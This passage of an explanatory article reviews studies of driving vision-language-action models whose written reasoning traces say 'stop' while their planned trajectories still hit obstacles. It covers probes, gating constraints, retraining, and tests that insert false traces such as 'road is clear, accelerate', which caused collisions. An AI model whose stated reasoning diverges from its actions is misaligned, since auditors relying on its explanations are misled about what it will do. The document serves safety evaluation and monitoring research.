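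### Uses that don't depend on faithfulness

A written trace can be useful even if it has no effect on the trajectory. If the text reads "stop for the pedestrian" and the trajectory continues at full speed, at least one of them is wrong, and a monitoring program can slow the car or alert the driver. The program needs a rule for what counts as a contradiction, and it can't catch cases where the text and trajectory are wrong in the same way. In the study by Mayumu and colleagues, trajectory errors were 34.5% larger on average in runs with low fidelity scores. Crowded scenes may cause both the low scores and the larger errors, but a low score can still serve as a warning.

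Better training labels could also make the text more accurate about causes. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its labels from a planner that follows written rules. When the planner chooses a trajectory, it records which constraints were active, which candidates it considered and how each one scored. This record is turned into text, and a vision-language-action model is trained on the text and the trajectory together. Unlike the labels in BDD-X or Alpamayo-R1, these describe how the planner chose the trajectory. However, the model trained on them can still learn to write the right reasons and produce the right trajectory separately.

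## A model that detects the obstacle and does not brake in time

A driving model can detect an obstacle, write that it will stop, and still plan a path through the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues studied this failure in Alpamayo-1.5, which, like the earlier model in *Alpamayo-R1*, writes a short chain of causes before it plans. They placed an obstacle in the lane and traced its effect from the camera image to the planned trajectory.

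*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the trajectory generator reads intermediate values that the vision-language part has stored for the images, the car's recent motion and the written trace. The generator can therefore use what the model has computed about the obstacle, but it may have learned in training to give that information little weight.

### Three questions about a missed stop

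A car can hit an obstacle for different reasons, which Cercola and colleagues separate with three questions:

1. Availability: can a probe read the hazard from the network's activations?
2. Sufficiency: can the trajectory generator produce a safe stop if someone gives it the right constraint directly?
3. Authority: does the plan change enough when the hazard changes and everything else stays the same?

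If the first two answers are yes and the third is no, they call this a "binding gap". Better cameras or a better generator would not close it, because the model already has the information and the ability to brake.

Authority is how much a model's plans differ with and without the hazard, given the same past motion. The paper counts authority as too low if the hazard changes the plan much less than some other input does and the car would still hit the obstacle. It sets no fixed minimum.

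### The same scene with and without an obstacle

The main experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead had a second version with the same street, car motion and camera positions but no obstacle. Cercola and colleagues tested 144 scenes with an obstacle and 24 without one at six sites, then 91 with an obstacle and 12 without one at six new sites with a different layout and appearance.

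The model planned six trajectories for each scene, and the researchers checked whether the area the car would sweep overlapped the obstacle's footprint, the patch of road it stands on. The two areas overlapped in 58.1% of trajectories at the first six sites and 65.0% at the new ones.

A linear probe on the image activations separated scenes with and without an obstacle almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random scene with the obstacle scores higher than a random scene without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two groups have 144 and 24 scenes, which makes 3,456 pairs, so an AUC of 0.998 would mean that about seven pairs are in the wrong order.

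The AUC compares scores with one another and involves no detection threshold. A high value means that some threshold would separate these scenes well, but engineers can't use it to determine where that threshold lies or whether it would work on other scenes. They also can't use it to determine exactly what the probe detects, because the paired scenes differ only in whether an object is there. A probe for "something in the lane" would do as well as a probe for "stationary obstacle that the car must brake for".

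The model did respond to the obstacles, but at 8 metres it braked too late in most of its trajectories, which slowed almost to a stop but still entered the footprint.

### Driving towards a stopped car

A single bad plan need not lead to a crash, because the model replans moments later. Cercola and colleagues tested whether replanning helps by running the model in closed loop in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. When they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about a quarter to about four fifths. Of the 18 scenes the model had driven without a collision, 13 ended in one with the vehicle added. While the obstacle was 8 to 24 metres away, gentle braking of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

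An inserted vehicle might look odd to the model, so a second test used a car that was already driving ahead in the recording. In one run that car continued as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a place it had passed in the recording. In 24 of the 38 scenes, the test car had to brake to avoid hitting the stopped car. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the first run, but still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. With so few scenes, the true collision rate is uncertain, and the paper's 95% interval is 33% to 75%.

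### Speed history, images and text

Cercola and colleagues tested what the plan does depend on by changing one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's recent motion shifted the plan along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written trace shifted it least. In another 120 clips with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic and other unusual events, the motion history still had about 12 times the effect of the images. For sideways movement, the images mattered much more.

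The ratio of ten or twelve makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because even an excellent planner needs the car's speed to work out how far it will travel. Over the 6.4 seconds of a plan, a car covers 53 metres at 30 km/h and 107 metres at 60 km/h. The paired scenes are better evidence, because the speed was the same in both scenes and only the obstacle should have shortened the plan.

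A comparison on real recordings also gives only limited evidence that the planner ignores the distance to obstacles. In 273 moments with a stationary object 8 to 45 metres ahead, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). Most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, which the driver could pass without braking. Even a good planner's planned distance would depend little on the distance to a car it is about to pass.

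In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of written traces that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased slightly, by 0.41 metres.

Cercola and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle changed both the image and the text, and the two changes may have had opposite effects. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, turned about its centre, leaves 1.35 metres more room in front of it, which could justify a slightly longer plan. The swapped traces avoid this problem because the images stayed the same, but most of those clips probably did not require an emergency stop.

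### A stopping constraint inside the generator

The question of sufficiency needs a way to tell the generator where to stop. The researchers left the network's weights alone and added a correction to each step in which the generator refines its random numbers into a trajectory:

next version = current version + network's change − strength × slope of penalty

The penalty is high for trajectories that run past a safe stopping point, so subtracting its slope shortens them. The stopping point follows from the obstacle's position:

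safe distance = distance to obstacle's centre − half its length − front of car − buffer

Here "front of car" is the distance from the car's reference point to its front bumper. Suppose the obstacle's centre is 20 metres away, half its length is 2 metres, the front of car is 4 metres and the buffer is 1 metre. The safe distance is then 20 − 2 − 4 − 1 = 13 metres. A plan that covers 18 metres overshoots by 5 metres, and the penalty grows roughly with the square of the overshoot. Other terms discourage reversing and jerky movements.

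With the obstacle's exact position and length, the share of trajectories entering its footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. In all the remaining cases at the first sites, the obstacle was 8 metres away, where a car or lorry left too little room to stop. So about a quarter of the original 58.1% was probably unavoidable, and the rest is a fairer measure of the model's failure.

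In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to none. The constraint was always on, and the car typically kept 18 metres away from the stopped car, much further than a human driver would. Cercola and colleagues made the car this cautious to test whether the generator could stop at all.

A strong enough penalty could force almost any generator to stop, so this result alone doesn't show that safe braking is within the network's normal range. There is some evidence that it is, because the uncorrected model planned to travel less than 8 metres in 20.1% of cases at the first sites, though in only 5.5% at the new ones.

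Engineers could also generate several trajectories and pick the safest, without correcting any. The paper argues that this would often fail, because all six trajectories entered the footprint in 21.5% of the real scenes. That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that only 2.5% of trajectories entered the footprint in real scenes with the normal camera input. The higher figure may come from a different input.

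### A threshold on the probe's score

A car on the road has no exact obstacle position to work from. Cercola and colleagues therefore trained one probe to detect an obstacle in the car's path and another to estimate its distance, both from the model's own image activations. The score of the first probe acts as a gate:

gate = score if score > threshold, otherwise 0

The gate multiplies the penalty on long trajectories, so the detection threshold now affects how the car drives. If the threshold were 0.5, for example, a score of 0.49 would add no penalty, 0.51 would add 51% of the full penalty, and 0.9 would add 90%.

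The first version of the probes summarised all image patches by their average, maximum and spread, which discards where things are in the picture. A second version added a telephoto camera. A third used a small attention network that keeps track of positions. These are the results at the new sites:

| Source of the constraint | Hazards detected | Average distance error | Trajectories entering footprint |
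|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | – | 65.0% |
| Probes on summarised patches | 55% | 3.28 m | 28.6% |
| Same, with telephoto camera | 66% | 2.43 m | 18.5% |
| Probes that keep positions | 81% | 2.21 m | 11.7% |
| Exact obstacle position | – | – | 6.0% |

Missed hazards explain most of the remaining failures. If the first version misses 45% of hazards and the model hits those as often as it did before, about 29% (0.45 × 0.65) of trajectories should enter the footprint. The observed share was 28.6%.

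A probe can rank scenes almost perfectly and still miss 45% of hazards, because a fixed threshold is sensitive to a shift in scores. If all scores at a new site are 0.3 lower, their order and the AUC stay the same, but many hazards fall below the threshold. The results are consistent with such a shift. At the first sites, the same version detected 81% of hazards and shortened plans on empty roads by an average of 4.63 metres. At the new sites, it detected fewer hazards and didn't shorten plans on empty roads. Distance errors also contributed, because the probe placed nearby obstacles too far away and the gate could let them pass.

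The absence of false alarms at the new sites is weak evidence, since only 12 scenes were empty. Even if the gate wrongly opened 20% of the time in such scenes, 12 independent empty scenes would have a 7% chance of producing no false alarm.

On a separate set of recordings, a vision detector found 71% of hazards and raised false alarms in 11% of ordinary scenes. Opening the gate on either the detector's signal or a call for caution in the written trace raised detection to 87% and false alarms to 18%. In 10,000 frames, of which 2% contain a hazard, adding the trace would find 32 more hazard frames and cause 686 more false alarms, about 21 for each extra hazard frame. With the better probe that the gate normally uses, adding the trace raised detection by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7 points.

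When the researchers moved the gate from CARLA to the simulator with reconstructed drives, its scores no longer separated scenes with a hazard from scenes without one. Retraining the probes on the new images restored much of their accuracy, so the activations still contained useful information. But the retrained probe was better at telling a vehicle from an empty road than at telling a stopped vehicle from a moving one, and a gate that reacts to any vehicle would brake in ordinary traffic. The paired scenes in CARLA could not have revealed this weakness because none of them had a moving vehicle ahead.

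### Two other driving models

Senna, another driving model that uses language, chooses a decision such as "decelerate" or "stop" instead of a trajectory. Cercola and colleagues compared its decisions with a stopped vehicle ahead and on a clear road. It chose to slow down or stop 12% of the time in both cases, although its text often described the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its input did change how often it braked.

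VaVAM plans trajectories from video alone and writes no text. In single plans, it entered obstacles' footprints much less often than Alpamayo-1.5. In closed-loop tests, however, the two models collided equally often in the same scenes, and VaVAM left the road in most runs. When the researchers gave it one repeated frame instead of a moving video, it never entered the footprint, because its trajectories were too short to reach the obstacle. A model can therefore have a low rate of entering footprints because it swerves off the road or barely moves.

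These models differ in too many ways to show a common cause. All the study's hazards came from simulators, and the paper is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. One of its four authors works at NVIDIA, which makes Alpamayo. The probe shows that information about the obstacle is available, but not that the generator uses it. To test whether it does, engineers could change the activations along the direction the probe reads and see whether the plan gets shorter.

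### Pedestrians and cars added to real images

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, came close to an independent replication. They added a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car to 1,045 real scenes from NVIDIA's recordings, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The object stood where the recorded car would arrive up to two seconds later. The table shows how often the plan was free of collisions that were the car's fault, with the object two seconds away. The columns for an unseen object check the plan for the original scene against an object that was not in the images:

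| Object | Alpamayo 1.5, unseen | Alpamayo 1.5, visible | Alpamayo 2, unseen | Alpamayo 2, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 2.7% | 37.8% | 2.1% | 36.2% |
| Standing pedestrian | 2.3% | 38.0% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Stationary car | 1.7% | 27.4% | 2.0% | 27.2% |

The hazard clearly influenced both models, but most plans still ended in a collision. The car had room to brake, since even at 40 km/h, the highest speed in the test, a deceleration of 2.8 m/s² would stop it within the distance it covers in two seconds at that speed.

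For pedestrians, the written traces nearly always changed to slowing or stopping and named the pedestrian. But Alpamayo 1.5 described the stationary car as stationary in only about a third of cases. Part of the failure with cars may therefore be that the model does not recognise that they are not moving, a distinction the retrained probe also made poorly.

Theodoridis and colleagues also replaced the traces with an order to come to a full stop immediately. This raised the share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 and by at most 2.6 for Alpamayo 2. More than half of Alpamayo 1.5's plans still led to a collision.

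*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* found an influence of a similar order of magnitude. After subtracting the effect of rewording alone, changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's trace moved its plan 14–19% as much as blanking the cameras did. When the unedited trace described a move to the left or right, the planned trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. However, on a bend, a car can move left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started.

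### Small changes that add up

In an earlier study, *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the text had a stronger effect. They drove Alpamayo 1.5 along an empty road in CARLA and replaced its trace with one about a car that required braking. This shortened a single plan by only 0.39 metres over two seconds, but when they kept inserting the text while the model drove, the car was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds.

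The dependence on speed history may explain how such a small change grows. Each slightly shorter plan slows the car, and the next plan starts from the lower speed. If so, the 0.41 metres in the test with the turned vehicle is of little use for predicting the effect of the same text over several seconds of driving.

Nguyen and colleagues also inserted "road is clear, accelerate" when there was a real obstacle. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Without the false text, the model stopped for the obstacle every time, whereas failures were frequent in the other two studies. However, the obstacles in this study were 50 to 60 metres away when the approach began, which gave the model more time to react, and there were only four runs per condition. The researchers call the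 measured influence of the text an upper bound because the model learned from real video and may process CARLA's artificial images less well.

NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) presents Alpamayo 1.5's explanations as a way to improve safety auditing and build trust. These explanations could help an auditor check whether the model had detected a pedestrian, but not whether it planned to stop.

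### Training the part that brakes

Theodoridis and colleagues tested a remedy on ReCogDrive, another driving model. They froze its vision-language part and retrained only the part that produces trajectories. Some training scenes showed objects in the car's path, with a target trajectory in which the car braked. Others showed objects beside the path and kept the original trajectory as the target, to prevent the model from learning to brake whenever an image looked edited. They also mixed in ordinary scenes.

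Before this training, seeing the object raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the share by 41.4 points, with almost no loss of performance in ordinary driving. The model also braked for animals, which were not in the training scenes. This suggests that the frozen part already contained information about a blocked path, but the trajectory part had not learned to use it.

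The researchers then used unedited images of real stationary cars and changed only the speed given to the model, choosing one at which the vehicle would soon hit the car ahead. After the training, the share of safe plans in these scenes rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, so almost half were still unsafe.
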